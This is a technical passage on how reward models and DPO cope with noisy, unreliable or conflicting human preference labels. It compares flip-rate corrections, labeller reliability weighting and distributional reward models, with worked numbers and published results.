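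A rough calculation suggests why the curve bends. With a flip rate of ε, the surplus of right answers over wrong ones is proportional to 1 − 2ε, so the number of comparisons needed to detect it grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)².

| Flip rate | Comparisons needed, relative to error-free answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

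A fixed dataset can absorb the move from 10% to 20% much more easily than the move from 40% to 45%.

Noise seems to do far less harm here than it did with the robot arm, where 10% noise was enough to ruin training, but the two experiments have different starting points and measures of success. The arm starts with no skills and either presses the button or doesn't. The language model is already competent, and its outputs only have to beat those of the original model more than half the time.

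Stronger regularisation, which is meant to stop a model from fitting its data too closely, didn't reduce the damage. Raising the KL weight λ sometimes made it worse, and raising the dropout rate, the share of the network that training switches off at random at each step, did significant harm. Both measures make it harder for the model to learn the right answers, not just the wrong ones.

Filtering worked better, at least for some types of noise. Gao and colleagues calculated a confidence level for each pair from the gap between its gold scores, and dropped the pairs below a threshold. A threshold of 80% removed more than half of the data but improved results at every level of stochastic and Gaussian noise, because those errors are concentrated in close pairs, which the filter removes. Random noise affects all pairs equally, so the filter left the error rate unchanged and didn't help. A threshold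 of 99% left too little data and made results worse in every case.

The filter used the gold reward model, but a developer who had one wouldn't need the human labels. In practice, a filter has to estimate the gaps from the noisy data, so these gains are closer to a best case than to what a developer should expect.

A model with 770 million parameters is very small by current standards, and later work only partly settles whether the pattern holds for larger models. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tests two variants of DPO that also use information about which preferences are stronger. As in the earlier study, their win rates fell as label noise rose. But their accuracy at picking the preferred response in test pairs barely changed, and even rose slightly for one variant, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the decline. *How Well Can Preference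 Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) gives a theory of how the expected error on new data grows with the noise rate when training runs for a limited number of steps. Both papers link more noise to worse results, but neither establishes that the steep part of the curve begins at around 40% for a much larger model.

### Does only the rate matter?

The three kinds of noise did similar damage at the same noise rate, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate matters and the type doesn't. Their filtering results limit this conclusion, because the filter worked on some types of noise and not on others.

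A bigger problem is that none of the three kinds of error depends on what a response says, except through its gold score. If many labellers who made such errors judged the same pair, most would still pick the better response. The errors also don't correlate with any feature of the text that the reward model could learn, so they can average out in training.

Suppose instead that labellers always prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious right one, that such pairs make up 20% of the data, and that every other label is correct. The noise rate is 20%, the same as if every label had a 20% chance of being reversed. More data would help the reward model learn the correct preferences if the flips were random, but here it would only reinforce the higher scores for confident wrong answers, and the language model would learn to produce them. The experiment doesn't test this kind of noise, so it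 can't show that the type of noise doesn't matter.

There is some reason to think real errors do depend on content. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* describes preference noise as varying with the prompt, with more disagreement when the prompt is complex or ambiguous, and warns that training a language model on the learned reward amplifies the errors. But more disagreement on hard prompts would push the reward in a wrong direction only if the errors tended to go the same way.

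Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme and measured how much each labeller's scores varied within a theme, relative to random selections of the same labeller's scores. The more consistent half of the labellers rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Removing the least consistent labellers reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

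This evidence is weaker than it looks, because requests within a theme can differ in severity. Someone who gives 20 to a mild request and 90 to a severe one counts as inconsistent, while someone who gives 95 to every request counts as perfectly consistent. Part of the 13 points may therefore reflect how finely people distinguish between requests. The researchers also leave open whether filtering or reweighting labellers in this way would produce a better reward model.

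The reactor requests are a more direct test. The two wordings asked for much the same thing, but their average scores across 91 people were 80 and 65. Asking more people would not remove that gap. But for the other two pairs of equivalent requests, the averages differed by about one point or less.

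## How can a reward be recovered when some labels are wrong?

Developers can correct for wrong labels if they know how the labels go wrong. The simplest assumption is that errors are random flips. The labeller forms a preference as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and then a slip of the finger reverses the record with probability ε, whatever the pair. If the labeller prefers A with probability p, the share of records that favour A is

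q = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p) = (1 − 2ε) × p + ε

The 10% of random answers that Christiano and colleagues allowed for is the case ε = 5%. At ε = 20% the distortion is much larger:

| True reward gap | Labeller prefers A | Records favour A | Gap read from the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 63.9% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 72.8% | 0.99 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 77.2% | 1.22 |

The last column shows the reward gap estimated by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the records with β = 1, without accounting for flipped labels. This estimate cannot exceed ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, however large the true gap is.

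When labels are flipped with a probability ε below one half, the order of the options is preserved, but the reward gaps estimated from each pair are no longer consistent with each other. Suppose ε is 0.2, A's true reward is 1 above B's, and B's is 1 above C's. The recorded labels then imply a gap of 0.57 between A and B and the same between B and C, which sum to 1.14, but a gap of only 0.99 between A and C. No reward function fits all three comparisons exactly. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit has a gap of 0.52 between neighbouring options and misses each recorded share of preferences by about one percentage point. Detecting such a small error would take thousands of comparisons of each pair, so a good fit is no evidence that the labels are clean.

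The distortion matters when a choice involves chance. If three outcomes have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2.3, a coin toss between the worst and the best has an average reward of 1.15, so it is better than the middle outcome. If labellers compare each of the other two outcomes with the worst one, the rewards estimated from the flipped records are 0, 0.57 and 1.07. The toss then has an average estimated reward of 0.54, so the middle outcome wrongly appears better.

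A low rationality coefficient doesn't cause this problem. Labellers with β = 0.57 and no flips would also produce the 63.9% in the first row, but a low β shrinks every gap by the same factor, so the coin toss would still come out ahead. The two explanations imply different error rates on easy pairs. At a true gap of 10, labellers with β = 0.57 pick the worse option 0.3% of the time, while a flip rate of 20% makes 20% of the records wrong. A developer could therefore estimate ε by including some questions with obvious answers, provided that flips are as common on those questions as on the rest.

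### Three corrections for a known flip rate

The plain method's loss for each recorded choice is −log m, where m is the model's probability for that choice. Each correction replaces this loss with a different one.

The most direct correction puts the flip rate into the likelihood:

−log[(1 − 2ε) × m + ε]

The fit is now best when (1 − 2ε) × m + ε matches the recorded share, which means m equals the labeller's true probability. From the 63.9% in the table, the fit recovers a gap of 1. As in the 2017 experiments, the loss for one record is limited, here to −log ε, or about 1.61 at ε = 20%. Because of this limit, the loss curve flattens where the model strongly contradicts a record, so training does little to correct a model that starts out confidently wrong.

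The conservative loss, which Eric Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023, treats each record as partly the opposite choice:

−(1 − ε) × log m − ε × log(1 − m)

The conservative loss follows from the flip likelihood by Jensen's inequality. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the conservative loss is an upper bound on the exact loss. Machine-learning practitioners call the same formula label smoothing, and Lee and colleagues used a version of it when they set a training target of 95%.

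With unlimited data, the conservative loss increases the error caused by flipped labels. It fits a probability of (1 − 2ε) × q + ε, which applies the squeeze a second time. True gaps of 1, 2 and 3 come out as 0.34, 0.56 and 0.68, further off than with no correction. The loss is still useful because it restrains a model that would otherwise memorise its labels, right and wrong. Language-model datasets usually contain each pair once, and on a single record the plain loss keeps widening the gap without limit. The conservative loss stops at m = 80%, a gap of 1.39.

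Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the opposite choice instead of adding it:

[−(1 − ε) × log m + ε × log(1 − m)] / (1 − 2ε)

This loss is unbiased, meaning its average over the random flips equals the plain loss on clean labels. Let L be the plain loss for the true preference and L′ the plain loss for its reverse.

1. With probability 1 − ε the record is right, and the corrected loss is [(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε).
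2. With probability ε the record is reversed, and the corrected loss is [(1 − ε)L′ − εL] / (1 − 2ε).
3. In the average, the L′ terms are −(1 − ε)ε and +ε(1 − ε), which cancel. The L terms add up to [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε), which is exactly 1.

For example, if the model gives the true preference a probability of 73%, then L is 0.313 and L′ is 1.313. At ε = 20%, the corrected loss is −0.02 for a correctly labeled record and 1.65 for a reversed one. The average, 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65, is about 0.313, which equals L. The correction needs more data because it is right only on average and can be quite wrong on any single record. The proof doesn't depend on the logistic function, and the same subtraction works for a separate reward model or for other losses.

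Ray Chowdhury and colleagues object that the other two losses are biased. The objection is fair for the conservative loss but much weaker for the flip likelihood, which still has its minimum at the true rewards even though its average value differs from that of the clean loss.

### How hard each record pulls

The losses also differ in how strongly one record pulls the model towards the recorded choice. For the plain loss the pull is 1 − m, so training concentrates on the records that the model gets wrong. The conservative loss subtracts ε from that, and the unbiased loss adds ε/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 20%:

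| Loss | Model contradicts the record (m = 5%) | Model undecided (m = 50%) | Model agrees (m = 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Flip likelihood | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Conservative | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Unbiased | 1.28 | 0.83 | 0.38 |

When the model gives a recorded label very low probability, the flip likelihood treats the record as a probable flip and gives it almost no weight. The unbiased loss makes its largest updates on those same records, so when the record is a flip, it moves the model in the wrong direction faster than the plain loss would. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues reply that correct records outnumber flips, so these larger updates are in the right direction on average.

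That answer relies on the pulls cancelling out across many records. The pull of the unbiased loss never falls below 0.33 here, even when the model agrees completely with the label. So on a pair that appears only once, a sufficiently flexible model can keep widening the gap forever while the loss falls towards minus infinity. The theory rules this out by bounding the model's parameters. In practice, developers would have to stop training early or use some other restraint.

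### What the guarantee promises

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the trained model's parameters is at most of the order of

1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons. To keep the same error, n has to grow by the factor 1/(1 − 2ε)², as in the rough calculation for Gao and colleagues' win rates: about 2.8 times at ε = 20% and 25 times at 40%.

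The bound assumes that the developer knows ε and that the starting model's responses cover the relevant features well. It also assumes a log-linear model, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features, as if training adjusted only the last layer of a network. The corresponding bound for full neural networks contains a term that doesn't shrink with more data. Because the bound is an upper limit for one method, it doesn't show that the flip likelihood would need more data.

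### The experiments

The main experiment used film reviews from the website IMDb. GPT-2 Large, an early language model, continued the opening words of each review in four ways, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward, with 1 for a fully positive review. The researchers kept pairs with a clear difference in reward, trained on 10,000 of them and flipped each label with a probability of 40%. They gave the corrected losses the true flip rate. These are the average rewards after training:

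| Method | Clean labels | Flipped, plain loss | Flipped, conservative loss | Flipped, unbiased loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model plus reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The unbiased loss gave the best result in both rows. With DPO, it did as well as training on clean labels, although the bound implies that this would take 25 times as much data. This is probably because the task is easy. DPO on clean labels had already reached 0.99 after a fifth of the training steps, so there was much more data than the task needed.

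In a second experiment they used Anthropic's human comparisons of chatbot responses and added no noise. Nobody knows the flip rate in this data, so they tried the unbiased loss with rates from 10% to 40% and found that 10% worked best. They then measured how much training raised the model's win rate against the responses that labellers had preferred. For Llama-2-7B, with GPT-4 as the judge, the improvement was 45.8% with plain DPO, 39.2% with the conservative loss and 51.2% with the unbiased loss. The comparison slightly favours their method, because they tuned the rate for the unbiased loss and reused it for the conservative loss.

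Other teams report weaker results for both corrections. *CompassDPO* (2026) randomly flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset, which is the kind of noise the corrections assume. With either correction, performance declined more slowly than with plain DPO, but it still dropped noticeably at the higher noise rates. *CompassDPO* proposes a rival method, so its results call for some caution, but so do the original results, which also come from papers proposing their own methods.

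### When the flip rate depends on the content

A uniform flip rate is convenient and hard to believe. Labellers presumably make more mistakes on two long, dense answers than on two short ones. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, keep the flip likelihood but give every pair its own ε, which a small logistic regression predicts from features of the pair:

- the average length of the two responses, and the difference in length
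- how probable the language model finds them, as a rough measure of how hard they are to read
- how highly the model being trained scores them, and how far apart the scores are

Training alternates between updating this flip model and the language model. A record with a predicted ε of 50% has no effect, and a record with a higher ε counts as evidence for the opposite choice.

Each recorded choice has to inform two estimates, the preference and the probability ε that the label was flipped, and these are hard to separate. If 63.9% of recorded choices favour one response, the reward gap could be 1 with 20% of labels flipped, or 0.57 with none flipped. Reversing every preference and replacing every ε by 1 − ε also leaves the predictions unchanged. Xu and colleagues prove that their method finds the right preferences if the flip model is right, and that the flip model converges quickly if the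 preferences are right. Neither result covers the real situation, where both start out wrong. In practice, they first train the flip model on what the language model has learned early in training, before it starts to memorise errors.

They tested the method on flips that they had generated themselves. A logistic model of pair features gave each pair a flip probability, and they reversed every pair above a threshold. This is how often each trained model picked the right response in clean test pairs after 40% of the training labels had been reversed:

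| Model and dataset | Plain DPO | Conservative | Unbiased | Content-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 58.6% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0% | 65.7% | 64.0% | 78.9% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 62.1% | 63.2% | 63.1% | 78.5% |

The gains also appeared in the text the models wrote. Llama's win rate against its starting model was 68.5%, compared with 56.1% when it was trained with plain DPO, and Mistral's was 59.0% compared with 35.4%. With 20% of the labels reversed, Llama's advantage over plain DPO shrank to about two points.

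The corrections that assume a uniform error rate barely improved accuracy here, and the unbiased loss usually did worse than no correction. So the kind of noise matters, even at the same error rate. Gao and colleagues concluded otherwise from experiments with noise that didn't depend on the text.

The size of the advantage is weaker evidence about human labels, because both the flips and the correction followed a logistic rule. The researchers did restrict the correction to the length features to create some mismatch. When they added no flips, the win rate changed by −0.2 points on UltraFeedback and +1.7 on HH_Golden.

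This flip model also can't represent errors caused by a bias towards longer responses. Its features are averages and absolute differences, which stay the same when the two responses swap places. The model can therefore learn that labellers make more mistakes when lengths differ a lot, but not that the bias causes mistakes only when the shorter response is better. Flip rates can also vary between labellers, and modelling that variation requires a record of who gave each label.

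### A few gross errors

Suppose instead that most labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and a few are badly wrong for unknown reasons. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give every pair i its own shift δ:

P(recorded choice) = logistic(reward gap + δᵢ)

A large shift δᵢ can account for a label that the reward contradicts. To keep the shifts from accounting for every label, training adds a penalty c × |δᵢ| to the loss for each pair. Because the penalty uses the absolute value, it keeps most shifts at exactly zero.

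Substituting the formula for the best shift into the loss shows that each record's influence is the smaller of 1 − m and c, where m is the record's probability without the shift. With c = 0.6, a record that the model rates at 5% has an influence of 0.6 instead of 0.95. The method limits how much influence one label can have, but it never reverses a label.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the estimated reward approaches the true one if the number of gross errors grows more slowly than the dataset. For example, if 1,000 comparisons contain 100 errors, 100,000 might contain 1,000. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) point out in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that there is no reason to expect this of human labels, because the share of wrong ones doesn't fall as a developer collects more. A further weakness is that the theorem sets the penalty at a level that corresponds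 to c = 1. Since 1 − m is always below 1, the limit then never applies and all the shifts are zero, so the guarantee holds just as well for plain training.

The evidence for the method therefore comes from experiments on three simulated robots, which measured performance as a share of what training on the true reward achieves. With moderate Bradley-Terry noise, the shifts raised performance from 67% to 85% for a four-legged robot and from 41% to 65% for a one-legged one. Another test reversed the labels of the pairs with the largest reward gaps. With a quarter of the data reversed in this way, plain training achieved 8–21%, and training with the shifts achieved only 16–26%.

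The language experiments used human labels with no added noise. Claude 3 Sonnet judged Llama-2-7B's responses against those of its starting model. On dialogue, the win rate rose from 59.9% with plain DPO to 64.1% with the fitted shifts, and on summaries it rose from 57.7% to 62.1%. With 800 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so these gains are suggestive but not conclusive. Filtering out low-confidence pairs did about as well on summaries and worse on dialogue, and it took twice as much training. The fitted shifts were non-zero for 10.8% of the summary pairs and 1.2% of the dialogue pairs.

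### How many flips can anyone find?

Such methods flag few pairs, perhaps partly because most flips can't be detected. A record that contradicts a close preference might be a flip or an ordinary change of mind, and there is no way to tell which. Luo and colleagues consider someone who knows the true rewards and must judge from a single record whether it is a flip, when both possibilities are equally likely beforehand. The best rule is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(gap)), which is 27% at a gap of 1 and 5% at a gap of 3. Finding every flip among n comparisons requires all the gaps to be around ln n or larger, which is 11 for 60,000 comparisons.

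Their own method gives each pair a weight from 0 to 1, where 1 means the label is trusted and 0 means training should reverse it. A weight stays at exactly 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label. They prove that the method learns the right direction of preference and finds the detectable flipped labels even when a fixed share of labels is wrong. The proof assumes a linear model, an initial fit that already points the right way, and gaps that grow faster than ln n.

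The win rate of their fine-tuned language model didn't fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, and it stayed above that of plain DPO trained on clean labels. This suggests that the method does more than undo the added flips. It may also discount errors already in the dataset, or it may reduce overfitting.

A weight of one half makes a record uninformative. *PLC-DPO* (2026) argues that earlier corrections neglect this case. When a labeller has no preference, the recorded choice is neither right nor reversed, so a method that must treat it as one or the other will teach the model a preference the labeller does not have.

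Some labels are wrong because an attacker flipped them. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal and colleagues, 2024) claims the first provable guarantees that a system can learn near-optimal behaviour from a fixed dataset in which an attacker has corrupted a given fraction of the pairs. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) bounds how far flipping up to K labels can move a log-linear model from the one that clean labels would produce, provided that training stays within a bounded region.

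### Correcting the reward instead of the labels

A Bayesian reward model can work without a flip rate. It starts from a prior, a distribution over possible rewards before any labels arrive, and a suitable prior gives low probability to rewards that would fit the wrong labels. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026), the reward is a sum over many hidden factors. Each factor contributes its strength in the response times a weight shared across all responses. The strengths and weights are random and can't be negative, and the prior favours values near zero, so only a few factors should matter for any one response. The method relies on the assumption that real preferences have this sparse structure and labelling errors don't.

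Duan and colleagues trained a reward model based on Gemma-2B on 40,000 comparisons with 10–40% label noise. At 40%, their method beat the plain Bradley-Terry model by up to 16.7% and nearly matched the plain model's performance at 10–20% noise. But it also led by 5.4 points on held-out comparisons and 13.3 on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness when they added no noise. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from a better reward model in general. Label smoothing, the reward-model version of the conservative loss, scored 68.5% on the held-out comparisons, against 68.8% for the plain model.

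This approach helps somewhat with the one-sided errors that random-flip corrections miss. On test pairs whose worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.49 for the plain model and 0.12 for the Bayesian one. However, the prior favours using few factors, regardless of which ones they are. If labellers consistently reward length, the prior gives no reason to discard it, because length is a simple explanation of their choices.

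## What changes when labellers differ in reliability or in what they want?

If a developer records who gave each label, the algorithm can give some labellers more weight than others. The simplest way is to keep the Bradley-Terry model but give each labeller their own rationality coefficient β. All labellers still share one reward function and differ only in how closely they follow it. At a reward gap of 1, a labeller with β = 2.2 picks the better response 90% of the time, and one with β = 0.41 picks it 60% of the time. The developer has to fix one labeller's β to set the scale, and the comparisons then determine the others relative to it.

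Ignoring the difference between labellers distorts the learned reward. With equal numbers of these two kinds of labeller and no record of which kind each labeller is, a Bradley-Terry fit estimates true reward gaps of 1, 2 and 3 as about 1.1, 1.7 and 2.0.

### Weighing votes by accuracy

When labellers disagree about the same pair, each vote should be weighted by the log-odds that its labeller is right, ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)), assuming that their errors are independent and neither response is more likely to be better beforehand. This weight is 2.20 for a labeller who is right 90% of the time and 0.405 for one who is right 60% of the time. One 90% labeller who chooses A therefore outweighs five 60% labellers who choose B, since 5 × 0.405 is about 2.03, whereas a majority vote would choose B. The probability that A is better is only 54%, and a sixth 60% labeller choosing B would reverse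 the result.

Developers don't usually know the accuracies, but they can estimate them together with the answers. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the method in 1979:

1. Guess the right answer to every comparison, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each labeller's accuracy from how often they match the guesses.
3. Recompute the probability of each answer, weighting the votes by accuracy.
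4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now using the probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers settle.

The method can estimate labellers' accuracies without an answer key, from how often they agree. Three labellers who are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time agree with each other on 74%, 58% and 56% of comparisons. If their errors are independent and they do better than chance, no other accuracies give those three rates. But labellers who all make the same mistakes, for example by preferring fluent but wrong answers, agree perfectly, so the method will rate them as perfect.

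Huang, Zong and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026). They estimated how often each labeller answers "first", "second" or "tie" when each of these is the true answer, which helps identify labellers who call ties to avoid committing themselves. They dropped every comparison whose most probable answer was a tie. They gave the remaining comparisons more weight in training when the reliable labellers agreed, but never a weight below one half.

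Their main dataset was MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons from 227 labellers. These are the results for Llama-3-8B with DPO, as win rates against a fixed GPT-4 model after a correction for length:

| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Labels combined with equal weight per labeller | 35.6% |
| The same, without the least confident labels | 36.1% |
| Equal-weight labels, with training weights for agreement | 35.8% |
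| Estimated answers, without training weights | 37.5% |
| Estimated answers and training weights | 38.3% |

This win rate rose in all twelve combinations of two datasets, two language models and three training methods, and the rise was statistically significant in eight. On a harder set of questions, two of the twelve got slightly worse.

It is less clear that the gains come from knowing who is reliable. The method classed 29% of the MultiPref comparisons as ties, up from 12% under equal weighting, so it also removed many contested pairs. On the second dataset, HelpSteer2, the share of ties rose from 12% to 32%. HelpSteer2 doesn't publish the labellers' identities, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list instead. They found systematic differences between positions, but position is a poor proxy for the labeller's identity. Removing contested pairs probably explains much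 of the improvement on HelpSteer2.

Sparse records are another problem. The least reliable labellers in MultiPref were mostly people who had labelled very little, so their low scores may just be bad luck. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, deals with this by shrinkage, which pulls each person's estimate towards the average:

estimate = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × average, where ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance in people's true typical scores, and V is the sampling variance of one person's estimate. Suppose people's typical scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the random error in a single score has a standard deviation of 20. After four scores, V is 400/4 = 100, which equals τ², so the method keeps half of the person's apparent deviation. After 36 scores, it keeps 90%.

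Raj used scores out of 100 from 1,394 people in PRISM. A shared reward model rated each response, and a separate straight line for each person converted that rating into a prediction of their score. Personal lines shrunk towards the average predicted held-out scores with a typical error of 23.3 points, against 25.5 for one line shared by everyone. They needed about five scores per person to beat the shared line, while personal lines without shrinkage needed 20. About 28% of people got worse predictions than the shared line gave, which is a particular concern if they are the people with unusual views.

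Accuracy at picking the preferred response of a pair stayed at exactly 68.3%, because a rising straight line never changes the order of two responses. The method corrects for differences in how people use the scale, such as some people scoring everything high, but it can't represent two people who want opposite things.

### Careless, or just different?

Chatbot users are a huge and unsupervised source of comparisons, since some products occasionally show them two responses and ask which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, assume that a user with attentiveness η picks response A with probability

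½ + η × (p − ½)

where p is the share of the whole population that prefers A. A user who picks A 60% of the time could be fully attentive with p = 60%, or 20% attentive with p = 100%. The choices alone can't distinguish these cases. Cai and Li therefore propose drawing the two responses from different language models and having experts measure how often the first model gives the better one. If the answer is 70%, attentive users should choose the first model about 70% of the time and careless ones about 50%, and the developer can drop the careless ones.

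This only works if users want the same things as the experts. A careful reader who likes the second model's style may also choose the first model 50% of the time. The filter will then classify that person as careless and discard their labels.

### What pooled comparisons add up to

Now suppose every labeller is careful but they don't all want the same thing. Two groups choose between responses A and B:

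| | Reward of A | Reward of B |
|---|---|---|
| First group, 51% of people | 1 | 0 |
| Second group, 49% of people | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 0.51 | 4.9 |

If nobody makes mistakes, A wins 51% of the comparisons, so the fitted reward puts A slightly ahead, although B does almost ten times as much good on average. The comparisons would be the same if the second group gained only 0.1 from B, and then A would be better on average. So no algorithm could recover the average from this data.

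Mistakes can help here, as they did with reward gaps earlier. If both groups follow the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, the first group often picks B by accident, the second almost never picks A, and B wins 63% of comparisons. This help is limited because even the strongest preference counts for only one vote. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), 90% of people slightly prefer a response (reward 1 against 0.5 for the alternative) that the other 10% find offensive (−10 against 0.5). With β = 1, the offensive response wins 56% of comparisons, although its average reward is −0.1 and the alternative's is 0.5.

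Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out what a pooled fit estimates in such cases. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the data, such as the labeller's group or the instructions the labeller was following. They prove that the fitted reward ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others.

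At the best fit, the reward model predicts as many wins for each option as that option actually got. A higher reward means more predicted wins, so the option with more wins must have the higher reward. This holds if labellers compare all pairs equally often and the reward model can fit any set of scores.

Borda count ranks options by average reward if people's deviations from the average are independent across options and equally spread for every option, with a mild condition on the shape of the spread. Random noise in people's judgements might meet these conditions, but the spread is unequal when some people love a response and others hate it, while everybody finds the alternative acceptable.

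A stranger consequence is that a poor option can change the order of two good ones. In this second example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, the two groups are equally large and β = 1:

| Response | Reward, first group | Reward, second group | Average | Share of wins without C | Share of wins with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 49.8% | 67.7% |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 | 50.2% | 56.8% |
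| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 25.5% |

C is nobody's favourite, but adding it puts A ahead of B because both groups prefer A to C, while the first group prefers C to B. The weak responses a developer includes in the comparisons can therefore determine which strong response wins.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists a different failing of Borda count, which is that it can pass over an option that beats every other option head to head. Suppose 51 people rank A first, B second and C last, and 49 people rank B first, C second and A last. A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, but B has the higher Borda count (about 75% of the maximum, against 51% for A). This result doesn't seem so bad, since nobody ranks B last and 49 people rank A last.

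It gives labellers a reason to lie. If the 51 people claim to rank B below C, B's count falls to 49% and A wins with 51%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labellers who understand the system can influence the reward this way.

### Learning a spread of rewards

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of rewards instead of a single number. One version uses a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

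P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, an S-shape much like the logistic. The other version spreads probability over a fixed set of reward values. Both learn from ordinary comparisons and don't need to know who the labellers were. A wide distribution is a warning that some hidden context affects how people judge that response.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, where some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The reward model's input didn't include which criterion was used. They measured the share of variation in reward that came from differences between responses rather than from the spread in each response's predicted reward. With the normal-distribution version, this share was 89% on the helpfulness data, 77% on the harmlessness data and only 53% on the two combined, so the method detected the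 conflict.

They also tested whether the reward models scored harmful answers higher than safe ones on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into answering a harmful request. The cautious variants below score a response by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of its average.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Identifies the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
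|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed values, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed values, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best variant nearly halved the rate of harmful preferences but lowered helpfulness accuracy by two points. All the improvement came from cautious scoring, since both distributional models did worse than the standard one when scored by their averages. The researchers tested only the reward model and didn't train a chatbot on it.

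A more basic weakness is that the formula draws the rewards of A and B independently, as if one person had judged A and another had judged B, so it can't represent cases where the people who love A are the same people who hate B. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) fits means and spreads to four datasets with several labels per comparison, which at least record how divided people were on each pair. However, a wide spread can still mean either that a response divides people or that it just confuses them.

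### Telling error from a difference in wants

This is the central difficulty. Suppose that on many similar pairs, 70% of the answers favour the short response and 30% favour the long one. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Same person, same question again | Same person, similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone wants short responses but errs 30% of the time | Gives the same answer 58% of the time | Dissents no more often than anyone else |
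| 30% of people want long responses | Gives the same answer every time | The same people keep dissenting |
| 30% of people always mistake length for accuracy | Gives the same answer every time | The same people keep dissenting |

When each question gets one anonymous answer, all three produce identical data. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) makes the general point that anonymous two-way choices cannot identify such distinctions, so developers need different data to draw them, however good the estimator is.

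Labeller identities and repeated questions help a developer distinguish the first row of the table from the other two. They are less conclusive in practice than in the table, because people with no real opinion also contradict themselves. Neither kind of data can separate a stable preference from a stable mistake, and *What Does Disagreement Mean?* does not claim that all persistent disagreement deserves respect. To tell preferences from mistakes, a developer needs information from outside the labels. One option is to tell the labellers that the long response contains a false claim and ask again. Those who switch were mistaken about the facts, and those who don't may like long responses.

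*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logically inconsistent labels and models disagreement about how good a response is when labellers agree on which of the two responses is better. This is sensible, but it doesn't address the hard case, where two people want the responses ranked in opposite orders.

Collecting several labels for the same prompt uses money that could buy labels for new prompts. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict what share of people would prefer each response, without the Bradley-Terry assumption. For the same budget of 50,000 labels, one label on each of 50,000 prompts gave better predictions than ten labels on each of 5,000, although the two datasets also called for different training methods. The labels came from another language model playing different personas, so the result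 may not hold for people. If it does, one label per prompt is the cheapest way to predict how people split, but close to the worst way to find out why they disagree.

Mistaking different preferences for different reliability can do harm, and so can the reverse. If we apply the reliability method to a group in which 60% of people always want short responses and 40% always want long ones, it treats the majority's choices as correct and estimates that the minority is always wrong. It then reverses the minority's votes, since the opposite of an answer that is always wrong is always right. If three members of the minority then judge a new pair and all choose the long response, the method rates the short one as better. Real labellers agree on many comparisons, so a minority would more often lose influence than have its votes reversed, but the estimates would still shift towards the majority's preferences.

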